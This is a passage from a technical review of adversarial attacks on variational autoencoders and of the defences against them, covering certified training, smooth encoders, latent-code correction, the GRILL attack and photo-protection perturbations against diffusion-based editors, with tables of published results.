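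Another variant borrows from SABR, a training method for classifiers. It first finds a damaging perturbation by attack, then pushes only a box around that perturbation, one tenth of the usual size in each direction, through the network. The training loss is no longer a valid bound, but it is less pessimistic. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this variant reduced the ordinary error from 0.0062 to 0.0054 and the certified error from 0.0153 to 0.0151, so the original settings were not the best available trade-off.

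Kaulen and colleagues found the same problem in research on classifiers, where most papers compare methods at one setting each. They tuned every method across the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, and found that recent progress was much smaller than the original papers suggested. The gap between 0.0089 and 0.0648 is too large to be explained by tuning, but smaller differences between VAE training methods may well be due to it.

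### Results on wireless channels

For the wireless experiments, Xu and colleagues reimplemented FIRE, the VAE that predicts radio channels, with seven linear layers in each network and 50 latent coordinates. They set the perturbation limit as a percentage of the average amplitude of the channel estimates. The table gives signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, so higher is better.

| Limit | Training | Ordinary | Certified | Under radio attack |
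|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Standard | 17.79 | 4.12 | 5.35 |
| | Adversarial | 17.81 | 6.89 | 7.18 |
| | CIVET | 16.58 | 15.02 | 16.27 |
| 20% | Standard | 17.79 | 1.28 | 14.32 |
| | Adversarial | 17.40 | 4.69 | 15.24 |
| | CIVET | 16.34 | 14.61 | 15.98 |
| 25% | Standard | 17.79 | −2.35 | 10.16 |
| | Adversarial | 17.40 | 3.17 | 14.09 |
| | CIVET | 15.82 | 13.88 | 15.43 |

At a limit of 25%, CIVET guarantees a squared error of at most about 4% of the signal's squared size. The bound for the standard model is 172%, which is too loose to be useful.

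The figures for the radio attack are less reliable. The standard model does far worse at a limit of 15% (5.35 decibels) than at 20% (14.32) or 25% (10.16). Standard training does not depend on the limit, and an attacker allowed 20% could reuse any perturbation of 15%, so a competent attack should do at least as much damage at the higher limit. Either the attack failed at 20% and 25%, or the table contains an error. The certified figures fall steadily as the limit rises, as expected.

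The radio attack also uses one perturbation for all inputs, while the certificate allows a different one for each input. Xu and colleagues expect that training against the weaker attacker alone would reduce accuracy less.

### Intervals or Lipschitz limits?

Xu and colleagues also trained VAEs with the Lipschitz limits of Barrett and colleagues. Both methods used fully connected networks with 10 latent coordinates for MNIST and the convolutional networks for CIFAR-10.

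| Data and limit per pixel | Training | Ordinary | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Lipschitz | 0.0049 | 0.0211 | 0.0253 |
| | CIVET | 0.0038 | 0.0197 | 0.0230 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Lipschitz | 0.0064 | 0.0409 | 0.0486 |
| | CIVET | 0.0043 | 0.0412 | 0.0507 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Lipschitz | 0.0083 | 0.0096 | 0.0105 |
| | CIVET | 0.0049 | 0.0054 | 0.0055 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Lipschitz | 0.0112 | 0.0252 | 0.0267 |
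| | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

CIVET is clearly better on CIFAR-10. On MNIST the certified errors are close, and at a limit of 0.3 the Lipschitz VAE's is lower (0.0486 against CIVET's 0.0507), although it reconstructs ordinary digits less well. The architecture made a bigger difference than the training method. At a limit of 0.1, CIVET's certified error was 0.0230 with the fully connected network and 0.0089 with the convolutional one.

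The Lipschitz rows in the comparison seem to show how well an interval-based verifier works on networks with limited slopes. They do not test the theorem of Barrett and colleagues, which limits the distance between two reconstructions, not the error against the original image. Xu and colleagues describe a single verifier for their certified results, which combines the functional Lagrangian approach with interval bounds. The certified errors on MNIST are only about 20% above the errors under attack. It is unclear why the gap is so small, since the layers of these networks act much like rotations, which make intervals grow.

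The two kinds of certificate also cover different sets of perturbations, neither of which contains the other. On MNIST, an L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows L2 norms of up to 2.8, far above the 0.22 that the Lipschitz theorem certified for constants of 5. But an L2 limit of 0.22 allows a single pixel to change by 0.22, which the L-infinity limit rules out. For classifiers, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the leading methods against L2 perturbations.

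CIVET's result can be restated in the terms that Barrett and colleagues use. For a digit whose certified error equals the convolutional model's average of 0.0089, the reconstruction of the original or of any altered version lies within 2.6 of the original image with probability at least 0.95. Two independent reconstructions, one of the original and one of an altered version, are therefore within 5.3 of each other with probability at least 0.95², or 90%. Barrett and colleagues used a looser tolerance of 8 and a lower probability of 50%. The CIVET bound holds for perturbations with L2 norms of up to 2.8, provided that no pixel changes by more than 0.1. For the fully connected network, the same calculation gives a distance of 8.5.

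The Lipschitz approach still has the advantage of a global margin, which intervals cannot provide. A CIVET certificate covers only one image, so each image requires a new calculation. The published figures are averages, so some images have weaker guarantees.

### Combining the two

Intervals and Lipschitz bounds can also be combined. Le and colleagues verified the decoder of DeepJSCC, a system that encodes an image directly as radio symbols and reconstructs it at the receiver. Like a VAE's decoder, this decoder works from a noisy code, but the noise comes from the radio channel.

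For the largest of three decoders, trained on CIFAR-10, the certified mean absolute error was above 1 at every noise level, which is useless because pixel values run from 0 to 1. Le and colleagues then trained the decoder further with a penalty on the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. The product fell from 215.6 to 25.5, and the certified error fell to 0.08. Unlike Barrett and colleagues, they did not need to fix the Lipschitz constant in advance, because the verifier checks the finished network.

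Le and colleagues also made the box of codes smaller. An error in the receiver's estimate of the channel rotates all the symbols by the same angle, but separate intervals for the symbols allow each one to rotate differently. They therefore added the rotation to the decoder as an extra layer, so that two numbers describe it for all symbols. On the largest decoder, this reduced the median certified error from 0.46 to 0.27. In CIVET, a change to the image likewise moves all the latent means together, but the support set lets them move independently. Accounting for their common cause might reduce the bound in a similar way.

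The box extends three standard deviations from each transmitted value. The noise in one coordinate stays inside this range 99.7% of the time, but the noise in all 512 coordinates of the largest model does so only about 25% of the time. To cover 95% of transmissions, as a support set would, the box would have to extend about 3.9 standard deviations. In a test with real radio hardware, the largest observed error was 0.082, below the certified limit of 0.128. The certificate starts from the code of an unaltered image, so it does not cover changes made to the image before encoding.

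*RST* (2026) also certifies VAEs, but in a different sense. Its certificate guarantees that the latent code keeps information about the input as training continues, though such a code can still be easy to attack. In one experiment on small colour photographs, a strong KL penalty drove an unconstrained VAE to stop using all 64 of its latent coordinates, while a VAE held within the certified limits kept using every one.

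## Do defences without guarantees hold up under stronger attacks?

Most defences for VAEs come without a certificate. Researchers change the training objective, or correct the latent code after an attack, and then measure how much damage known attacks still do. A weak attack can make a vulnerable model look robust, so the tests need as much scrutiny as the defences.

### Penalizing dependence between coordinates

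Willetts and colleagues attribute the amplification in both the encoder and the decoder to too little latent noise. Without enough noise, a VAE can act like a lookup table, in which neighbouring codes decode to unrelated images. More overlap between the latent distributions of different images should prevent this. A β-VAE increases the overlap but greatly reduces image quality, so Willetts and colleagues raised the weight on only one part of the KL penalty, the total correlation.

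Total correlation measures how strongly the coordinates of the code depend on one another across the dataset. Let q(z) be the average of the encoder's distributions over all training images, and q(z₁), q(z₂) and so on the distributions of its separate coordinates. The total correlation is

KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) q(z₂) … q(z_d) )

and it is zero when the coordinates are independent. For two Gaussian coordinates with a correlation of 0.9 it is −½ ln(1 − 0.9²), or 0.83, and with a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.14. A TC-VAE multiplies this term by β. On CelebA with β = 10, the encoder standard deviations levelled off in a β-VAE but not in a TC-VAE.

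Willetts and colleagues ran latent attacks on pictures of simple shapes, chairs and faces, trying 50 weights for the attack's penalty on each pair of images. Raising β, the weight on the model's total correlation penalty, above 1 left the attacker much further from the target's latent distribution, though in many cases the benefit shrank when β became too large. The link between total correlation and robustness is indirect. If the codes of all the images together formed a Gaussian with independent dimensions, the total correlation would be zero even if each image's code had almost no noise, so the model could still be a lookup table.

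Kuzina and colleagues could not reproduce a consistent gain in VAEs with a single level of latent variables. They ran untargeted attacks on the encoder and measured the structural similarity between the reconstructions of the original and altered images. Higher similarity means more robustness.

| Data | Limit per pixel | Plain VAE | β-VAE | TC-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
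| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

These figures come from their appendix. Their main text gives 0.75 and 0.50 for the β-VAE on coloured digits, but those are its scores on ordinary MNIST, so this is probably a copying error.

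The TC-VAE clearly beats the plain VAE only on MNIST at the larger limit. This is probably not because the penalty was too weak. Kuzina and colleagues trained models with β = 2, 5 and 10 and kept the most robust, apparently those with β = 2, since their reconstruction errors match the ones reported. The difference in attacks may explain more, because Willetts and colleagues tested whether an attacker could reach a chosen target, and a model can resist that while still failing to reconstruct the original image. The datasets also differed, so the two results need not contradict each other, but the penalty's benefit does not carry over reliably between tests.

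### Adding levels of latent variables

The penalty alone gave limited protection and blurred the images, so Willetts and colleagues combined it with a hierarchical VAE. Their first attempt used a simple chain, in which each level of latent variables determines the next and only the lowest level is used to generate the image. The penalty did not help there, and they suggest this is because an attacker has to control only the lowest level. In their final design, the Seatbelt-VAE, the decoder receives all the levels, and the penalty applies to the top one.

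Each model faced 500 attacks of each of three types, using 10 pairs of images and 50 penalty weights. Two types attacked the latent space, one using the KL divergence and the other the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The third attacked the output. Seatbelt-VAEs with four levels resisted all three types better than single-level models. At the largest β, the KL divergence that the attacker could not remove grew by a factor of about ten million, but the negative log-likelihood of the target image only doubled. The likelihood measures the damage better, because the KL divergence can grow greatly when standard deviations shrink, even if the picture doesn't change.

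They also trained classifiers on the latent codes and attacked the VAEs using images with a different label as targets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Model | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Plain VAE | 72 | 15 |
| | TC-VAE | 69 | 46 |
| | Seatbelt-VAE | 78 | 57 |
| CIFAR10 | Plain VAE | 57 | 16 |
| | TC-VAE | 49 | 26 |
| | Seatbelt-VAE | 48 | 39 |

The smaller drop on CIFAR10 is partly due to a lower starting point. The attack was also milder than those in later work, because it copied the code of another image instead of trying to fool the classifier directly. When Kuzina and colleagues attacked the classifier itself on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the TC-VAE's accuracy fell from 86% to 5%.

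In a CelebA example, the attack on the Seatbelt-VAE hardly altered the input. Willetts and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, reasoning that a larger change would not have improved the attack. But an optimizer also stays near its starting point when its gradients vanish. The output attacks make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out, since their gradients must also pass through the encoder.

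The choice of levels to attack could also matter. Willetts and colleagues attacked all of them together because they found this more effective than attacking only the top or bottom one. But on NVAE, Kuzina and colleagues had more success in 2021 matching the top two levels than matching eight.

### Training the encoder on images outside the dataset

The VAE objective evaluates the encoder only at the training images. *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect of this with a toy VAE that has a finite number of possible inputs and codes. Its encoder is a table with one row for each input. The row for an input that never occurs in the training data has no effect on the objective, so it keeps its random starting values. In this experiment, the trained decoder was smooth but the encoder was not, so two neighbouring inputs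 could have very different codes.

Their remedy, the smooth encoder, creates extra inputs during training:

1. For a training image x, search within a fixed radius for an altered image x′ whose latent distribution is as far as possible from that of x.
2. Measure the gap between the two latent distributions with a version of the Wasserstein distance.
3. Add the gap to the training loss, so that the encoder learns to close it.
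4. Train the decoder to reconstruct only the original x, so that the altered images do not distort its picture of the data.

For Gaussians with independent coordinates, the ordinary squared Wasserstein distance is ‖μ − μ′‖² + ‖σ − σ′‖². If the means differ by 1 in one coordinate and the standard deviations are equal, the squared distance is 1 whether those standard deviations are 0.1 or 0.5. The KL divergence would be 50 at 0.1 and 2 at 0.5. The Wasserstein penalty therefore pushes the means together even where the standard deviations are large.

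The search makes training about four times as slow. *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) trains on the VAE's own output instead of altered images. The model encodes an image as z, decodes z into a new image, and encodes that image as z′. A plain VAE often fails to return to the same code, and repeated round trips can turn an image into a different one. The new objective rewards a z′ close to ρz, where ρ is just below 1. It treats z′ as a draw from a Gaussian with mean ρz and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²), which is about 0.22 when ρ = 0.975. This term trains only the encoder. Song and colleagues later used a similar round trip to counter posterior collapse.

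To test both methods, Cemgil and colleagues froze the encoder, trained a linear classifier on the encoder means, and searched for perturbations that would change the classifier's answer. The table shows the classifier's percentage accuracy at recognising MNIST digits in seven colours.

| Training | No attack | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 93.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 1 |
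| Smooth encoder, radius 0.1 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Smooth encoder, radius 0.2 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 87.3 | 4 |
| Autoencoding VAE | 97.3 | 88.1 | 54.8 | 1.5 |
| Autoencoding step added after training | 94.1 | 72.8 | 20.8 | 1.5 |

A smooth encoder trained at a radius of 0.1 is almost useless at 0.2. The autoencoding VAE loses accuracy more gradually, although its training included no attacks. *Robust VAEs via Generating Process of Noise Augmented Data* (2024) also criticizes smooth encoders for assuming that the defender knows the type of attack in advance. In the last row, the researchers trained a finished VAE further on only its own samples, so the method can improve an existing model without access to the original data.

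The attacks on smooth encoders were fairly strong, with 100 steps from each of 10 starting points. Cemgil and colleagues report that accuracy was typically much higher under weaker attacks, such as 50 steps from a single starting point. Testing a defence only with the weaker attack would have overstated its robustness.

### Robust answers to easy questions

The results on CelebA are harder to interpret. Both groups of models were tested on yes-or-no questions about faces, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after the attack. A plain VAE scored about zero under attack on every task.

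| Question | Smooth encoder | Autoencoding VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Bald? | 97.4 → 86.5 | 97.9 → 85.2 |
| Moustache? | 95.7 → 84.4 | 96.1 → 91.5 |
| Necklace? | 88.0 → 78.9 | 86.1 → 78.4 |
| Glasses? | 95.7 → 33.0 | 95.4 → 68.9 |
| Smiling? | 85.7 → 1.1 | 77.7 → 3.6 |
| Lipstick? | 80.3 → 0.6 | 81.0 → 7.3 |

Only about 2% of the faces in CelebA are bald, so a classifier that always predicted "not bald" would be right about 98% of the time, and no attack could change its prediction. The same is roughly true of moustaches and necklaces. The high accuracy under attack for these attributes may therefore come from classifiers that hardly use the code. About half of the people are smiling, and about half wear lipstick, so classifiers for those attributes have to use the code to be accurate, and their accuracy under attack is close to zero. The coloured digits are better evidence because a classifier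 can't score well on ten digits by always predicting the same one.

These tests also measure what a linear classifier can extract from the latent code, so they are weaker evidence about the reconstruction, which is what people rely on when they use the autoencoder to exchange pictures.

Kuzina and colleagues raised a different doubt, about image quality. On coloured MNIST, their plain VAE had a mean squared error of 261 and a Fréchet inception distance of 2.1, while the published figures for the autoencoding VAE are 1,372 and 15.5. The Fréchet distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. They suspected a mistake in the two papers and contacted the authors, who were working with them on the problem when the 2022 paper appeared. No published correction seems to have followed.

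The gap must come mainly from the networks, the scaling of the pixels or the evaluation, because the plain VAE in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* already had an error of 1,369 and a distance of 12.4 before the defence was added. In that paper, the defence raised the error by only 0.2% but the distance by about a quarter. Poor reconstruction does not explain the robustness, since the two groups' plain VAEs were about equally easy to attack. With a limit of 0.1, accuracy on the digits fell to 5.8% in one study and 4% in the other.

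### Correcting the code after an attack

Kuzina and colleagues leave training alone and repair the code when the model is in use. They start from the hypothesis that an attack moves the code to a region of low posterior probability. For an altered image x_a, the posterior is

p(z|x_a) ∝ p(x_a|z) p(z).

Suppose an attack on an image of a 4 makes the encoder return a code that decodes to a 0. The altered image still looks mostly like a 4, so it is very improbable under that code. Assume the decoder has Gaussian outputs with standard deviation 1. If the 0 is an L2 distance of 8 from the altered image and another code's reconstruction is 3 away, the image's log-likelihood is (64 − 9)/2 = 27.5 higher under the second code. The defender can use this difference to detect that the encoder went wrong and to look for a better code.

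For the search they use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is known only up to a constant factor. The code moves like a ball on a landscape whose height is

U(z) = −ln p(x_a|z) − ln p(z)

so valleys are regions of high posterior probability. The procedure is:

1. Start from a random code drawn by the encoder for the altered image.
2. Give the code a random push, a momentum vector m drawn from a standard Gaussian.
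3. Let it roll for 20 small steps, using the gradient of U.
4. Compute the total energy, U + ½‖m‖², before and after. Accept the new code if the energy has not risen. If it has risen by an amount e, accept with probability exp(−e), and otherwise return to the old code.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times and decode the final code.

Kuzina and colleagues sample latent codes, although searching directly for the most probable code would be simpler. They prefer samples because the decoder learned from random codes, which are rarely the most probable ones, and because randomness may make the defence harder to attack.

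In a test of the hypothesis on 500 altered MNIST images, the codes had higher posterior probability given the original image after the correction, as predicted. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a p-value of 0.029. If the test compared two sets of 500 values, that p-value corresponds to a gap of only about 9 percentage points, which is modest support for the hypothesis.

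### What the theory promises

The theoretical case rests on the total variation distance, TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1. Let q⁽ᵗ⁾(z|x_a) be the distribution of the code after t rounds of correction. Kuzina and colleagues prove that

TV[ q⁽ᵗ⁾(z|x_a), q(z|x) ] ≤ TV[ q⁽ᵗ⁾(z|x_a), p(z|x_a) ] + √( ½ KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) ) ) + o(√‖δ‖).

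The left side compares the corrected code for the altered image with the encoder's ordinary code for the original. On the right, the total variation term shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The KL divergence term measures how well the encoder approximates the posterior for the original image, and does not depend on the attack. The remainder represents the shift in the posterior, and shrinks faster than √‖δ‖ as the perturbation δ approaches zero.

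The proof of the last part uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1. This makes the slope of the log posterior, averaged over codes, zero, so the KL divergence between the posteriors of x and x + δ has no term proportional to δ. For small perturbations, the divergence therefore grows only with the square of the perturbation's size.

This statement concerns vanishingly small perturbations and gives no number for a perturbation of a given size, so it is not a certificate. In the earlier linear example, with a decoder that outputs 5z plus noise of standard deviation 1, the KL divergence between the two posteriors is 0.48δ². A perturbation of 0.1 adds about 0.05 to the bound. A perturbation of 3 adds 1.47, which makes the bound useless because total variation distance never exceeds 1. The attacks in the experiments changed each of 784 pixels by up to 0.2, so the L2 norm of a perturbation could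 reach 5.6.

The encoder's error can make the bound useless even without an attack, since a KL divergence of 2 brings the error's term in the bound to 1. More flexible encoders have a smaller error, which Kuzina and colleagues see as a reason why hierarchical VAEs might be more robust.

### Better pictures, worse codes

The table shows results for a plain VAE with and without the correction, against an attacker who did not know about it. Similarity again compares the reconstructions of the original and altered images, and accuracy is that of a linear classifier trained on the encoder means.

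| Data | Limit | Similarity | Similarity, corrected | Accuracy | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | | | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Fashion MNIST | none | | | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Coloured MNIST, digits | none | | | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
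| | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The correction repairs many reconstructions, especially of coloured digits, but helps much less on clothing. It also improves reconstructions of unattacked images, lowering the mean squared error on MNIST from 579 to 478. However, the classifier's accuracy on unattacked coloured digits drops from 100% to 42%, which contradicts Kuzina and colleagues' claim that the method does not reduce performance on inputs without an attack.

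Much of this drop probably comes from a mismatch between the codes and the classifier. The classifier was trained on encoder means, but the correction returns a random code from elsewhere in the posterior. The high similarity shows that the decoder can still use such a code, so the information about the digit is not lost. A classifier trained on corrected codes might do better. With the current classifier, the correction's accuracy on coloured digits is 16% and 11% for the two limits, against a reported 88% and 55% for the autoencoding VAE.

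Adding the correction to a TC-VAE also made it more robust, but on MNIST the corrected TC-VAE did worse than a corrected plain VAE. Its similarities for the two limits were 0.79 and 0.65, compared with 0.88 and 0.76 for the corrected plain VAE.

The correction slows reconstruction. An MNIST digit took 0.05 seconds with 500 rounds, compared with 0.0001 seconds without the correction, and a face in NVAE took 63 seconds with 1,000 rounds, compared with 0.43 seconds. On MNIST and coloured digits, most of the benefit came within the first 100 rounds.

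### Attacks that lose their gradient

All of these tests rely on gradient-based attacks, and the gradient can shrink as it passes back through the layers to the input. If ten layers each shrink it tenfold, one ten-billionth of the original remains. Ramanaik and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to ill-conditioned layers, whose singular values range from large to almost zero.

The near-zero singular values also shrink a perturbation as it passes forward through the network, so a small gradient means that small changes to the current image do little harm. A small gradient hides a weakness only if the network responds much more strongly elsewhere within the permitted limit and the attack doesn't get there because the gradient gives it no useful direction.

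The stronger attack that they built, called GRILL, can reach such places because it multiplies the change in the output, D, by the summed changes in the earlier layers, S. The gradient of this product is

S ∇D + D ∇S.

Suppose D is 2, S is 10, and brightening one pixel changes D at a rate of 0.0001 and S at a rate of 0.5. The output attack would have only the 0.0001 to follow. The product of D and S changes at a rate of 10 × 0.0001 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.001, so an attack on the product keeps moving. Once it has changed the layers close to the input enough, the output may become sensitive again.

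An attack that maximized S alone did less damage, particularly on NVAE, so the output term matters. The published comparison leaves out the sum D + S, so it is less clear that multiplication is the best way to include that term. Using more of NVAE's layers made the attack stronger, and each step took the same amount of computation as a step of a latent attack.

The table compares the L2 damage to the output caused by GRILL and by the strongest older attack on each model. DiffAE and MAE are other kinds of autoencoder. DiffAE decodes with a diffusion model, and MAE reconstructs images that have parts missing. The last column gives the gains when the model used the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo correction and the attacker accounted for it.

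| Model | Extra damage, no defence | Extra damage, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | about none | up to 78% |
| TC-VAE | up to 13% | up to 35% |
| NVAE | 38% to 57% | up to 102% |
| DiffAE | 14% to 16% | up to 15% |
| MAE | about none | none |

Without a defence, GRILL's largest gain was on NVAE, which has near-zero singular values throughout. It gained almost nothing on the β-VAE and MAE, which do not. This pattern fits the explanation that GRILL works by restoring gradients. The TC-VAE fits less well because GRILL gained up to 13% on it even though it has no severely ill-conditioned layers. Ramanaik and colleagues suggest that GRILL has benefits beyond restoring gradients.

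The comparison on NVAE and DiffAE omits output attacks because decoding took a lot of compute. Output attacks can expose weaknesses that latent attacks miss, as they did with DRAW, so they might have achieved some of GRILL's gain on NVAE. All the figures come from a single perturbation applied to many images. For perturbations made for one image at a time, Ramanaik and colleagues show examples from NVAE and DiffAE in which GRILL did visibly more damage, but they report no averages.

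### Attackers who know the defence

Smooth encoders and total-correlation penalties change only the weights, so anyone who attacks the finished model also attacks the defence. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead adds a step after encoding, which an attacker can ignore or include. Kuzina and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the attacker ignores this step, because it needs the decoder, which the attacker may not have. In the kitten scenario, however, the attacker has a copy of the whole VAE.

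They did test an informed attacker on the reconstructions. This attacker ran the correction on both the original and the altered image and maximized the distance between the two corrected codes. The attack failed when the size of the alteration was moderately limited, as the two reconstructions stayed about as similar as the two inputs. When the limit was very large, the attack turned the input itself into a different digit, changing a 4 into a 0 in one example and into a 9 in another, so this result hardly counts against the defence.

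The attack may have failed partly because each update ran a new random correction, so the gradient pointed in a different direction each time. Kuzina and colleagues count this as an advantage of their method, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner overcame the misleading gradients that randomness caused in classifier defences by averaging them over many random runs. The objective used against the VAE, as written, draws only one corrected code for each image. Kuzina and colleagues leave more sophisticated adaptive attacks to future work, and their classifier results all come from attacks that did not account for the correction.

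GRILL's results show that attacks can do more damage against the correction than the older ones did. On the β-VAE, GRILL did no more damage than the older attacks when there was no defence, but up to 78% more once the correction was in place. Ramanaik and colleagues explain that the correction acts directly on the latent code and so suppresses the older attacks more, while GRILL can still use the gradients of earlier layers.

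The correction still helped, because informed attacks did less damage overall than attacks on undefended models. The percentages measure how much more damage GRILL did than the older attack, not how much of the protection it removed. For example, if the correction had cut the damage from 10 to 2, a gain of 102% would raise it to about 4.

Ramanaik and colleagues did not run GRILL on smooth encoders, the autoencoding VAE or the Seatbelt-VAE. The Seatbelt-VAE most needs this test because it is hierarchical like NVAE, where the older attacks missed the most, and because the attack on it in the CelebA example barely moved from its starting point.

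## Are the VAEs inside deployed systems fragile too?

Most of the VAEs attacked so far only reconstruct digits, clothing or small photographs in experiments. Image generators, wireless networks and image codecs also contain VAEs, where other software or people rely on the VAE's output.

### Photographs that resist editing

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Running these steps on every pixel is slow, so a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion runs them on the codes of a VAE. When the model edits a photograph, the VAE's encoder turns it into a code, a large network called the denoiser changes the code to follow a written instruction, and the decoder turns the new code into a picture.

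Here the attacker may be the owner of the photograph. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, introduced PhotoGuard, which perturbs a photograph before its owner posts it, in order to spoil later edits. One version, the encoder attack, is a latent attack with a plain grey image as its target:

minimize ‖E(x + δ) − z_grey‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

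where E is the encoder and z_grey is the code of the grey image. If the attack works, the denoiser starts from a code that holds little information about the photograph.

The other version, the diffusion attack, is an output attack on the whole generator. It searches for a perturbation that turns the final edited picture into a chosen target, such as a grey image. Passing gradients back through all the denoising steps took more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card has, so Salman and colleagues used only a few.

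They made 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared each edit of a protected photograph with the same edit of the original. The average structural similarity was 0.58 with the encoder attack and 0.50 with the diffusion attack, compared with 0.75 for random noise of the same size. One edit was meant to turn two men watching tennis into two men at a wedding. The edited picture still contained two men in wedding suits after the encoder attack, though with visible flaws, but it contained no suits after the diffusion attack.

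The comparison somewhat favours PhotoGuard. Salman and colleagues first looked for a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the original, then reused it on the protected version. A real editor would look for a seed that works on the protected version.

### Is the encoder or the denoiser the weaker part?

Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, argue that the encoder is the weak part. They put pixels and codes on a common scale and found that, for three protection methods including PhotoGuard, the largest change in the code was up to 10 times the largest change in the pixels. The edited pictures also had much the same flaws as pictures that the VAE had encoded and decoded without the denoiser. When Xue and colleagues perturbed the code directly, allowing a change nearly ten times as large as for pixels,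 the denoiser still worked reasonably well. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) likewise found that attacks became much weaker when they could not use the encoder's gradients.

*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) comes to the opposite conclusion. In its experiments, each attack changed pixels by up to 0.1 to disturb one component's output as much as possible. The CLIP score, which measures how well an edited picture matches the instruction, was 34.7 for untouched photographs. It fell to 33.8 under attacks on the encoder and to 29.9 under attacks on the denoiser. For inpainting, where the model redraws only part of a picture, the two attacks were about equally effective.

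These findings conflict less than they seem to. The CLIP scores all come from perturbations to the pixels, so even the attacks on the denoiser had to go through the encoder. The encoder may supply most of the amplification, while the attacker uses the denoiser's response to find which shifts of the code do the most harm. The encoder attack in that comparison was also weak, and by one measure of similarity it did no more harm than random noise. It ran for 15 steps without a target, while PhotoGuard's encoder attack ran for 200 steps towards a fixed target.

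The failure of direct attacks on the code doesn't prove that the denoiser is robust either. Xue and colleagues describe the denoiser's gradients as weak and unstable, and Ramanaik and colleagues found that weak gradients can hide serious vulnerabilities in autoencoders.

Newer editors use transformers as denoisers. Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Copying As Defense*, ran PhotoGuard's encoder attack on two of them, FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit, with changes of up to 12/255 per pixel. They compared it with their own method, which makes the early layers of the denoiser attend almost entirely to the original photograph, so the model copies the photograph instead of editing it. The table gives the percentage of edits that a vision-language model judged successful, so lower means better protection.

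| Editor and photographs | No protection | Encoder attack | Attack on the denoiser's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext, portraits | 82.0 | 78.0 | 16.0 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, full-body | 81.6 | 81.8 | 5.1 |
| FIBO Edit, portraits | 80.0 | 82.3 | 18.3 |
| FIBO Edit, full-body | 81.8 | 81.3 | 56.4 |

The encoder attack hardly changed the success rate, but in the full-body photographs edited with FLUX.1 Kontext, it lowered a score for how closely the face matched the original from 0.78 to 0.57. The attack evidently changed the code the editor received, but the editor still carried out the instruction.

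The attack on attention also passes through the VAE, so a small change in the pixels can still steer the denoiser. But to protect a photograph from these editors, its owner has to choose the perturbation for its effect on the denoiser. On FLUX.1 Kontext this took about 11 minutes per photograph, compared with half a minute for the encoder attack.

### How long does the protection last?

Once other people have downloaded a photograph, its owner can't change their copies. Salman and colleagues acknowledged that cropping or filtering might remove the perturbation and that future models might be unaffected by it. They proposed that developers train new models to remain susceptible to old perturbations.

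Later work confirmed that the protection is easy to lose. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) showed that ordinary compression undoes PhotoGuard's encoder attack. A larger perturbation survives compression better but, according to *DCT-Shield* (2025), makes the protected picture noisy. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested popular tools meant to prevent the imitation of artists' styles and found all of them easy to bypass, even with simple techniques such as upscaling. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, removed the perturbations of six schemes with general-purpose image models. For two of the schemes, they also tried and failed to design perturbations that would survive this treatment.

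In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how much the protection depends on one particular encoder. They retrained Stable Diffusion's encoder for about an hour to give a noisy photograph nearly the same code as a clean one. When they passed PhotoGuard's pictures through the new encoder and the old decoder before editing, the squared difference between the resulting edits and those of unprotected photographs fell by about 40%. A second purifier, with a different architecture, reduced the difference by nearly half.

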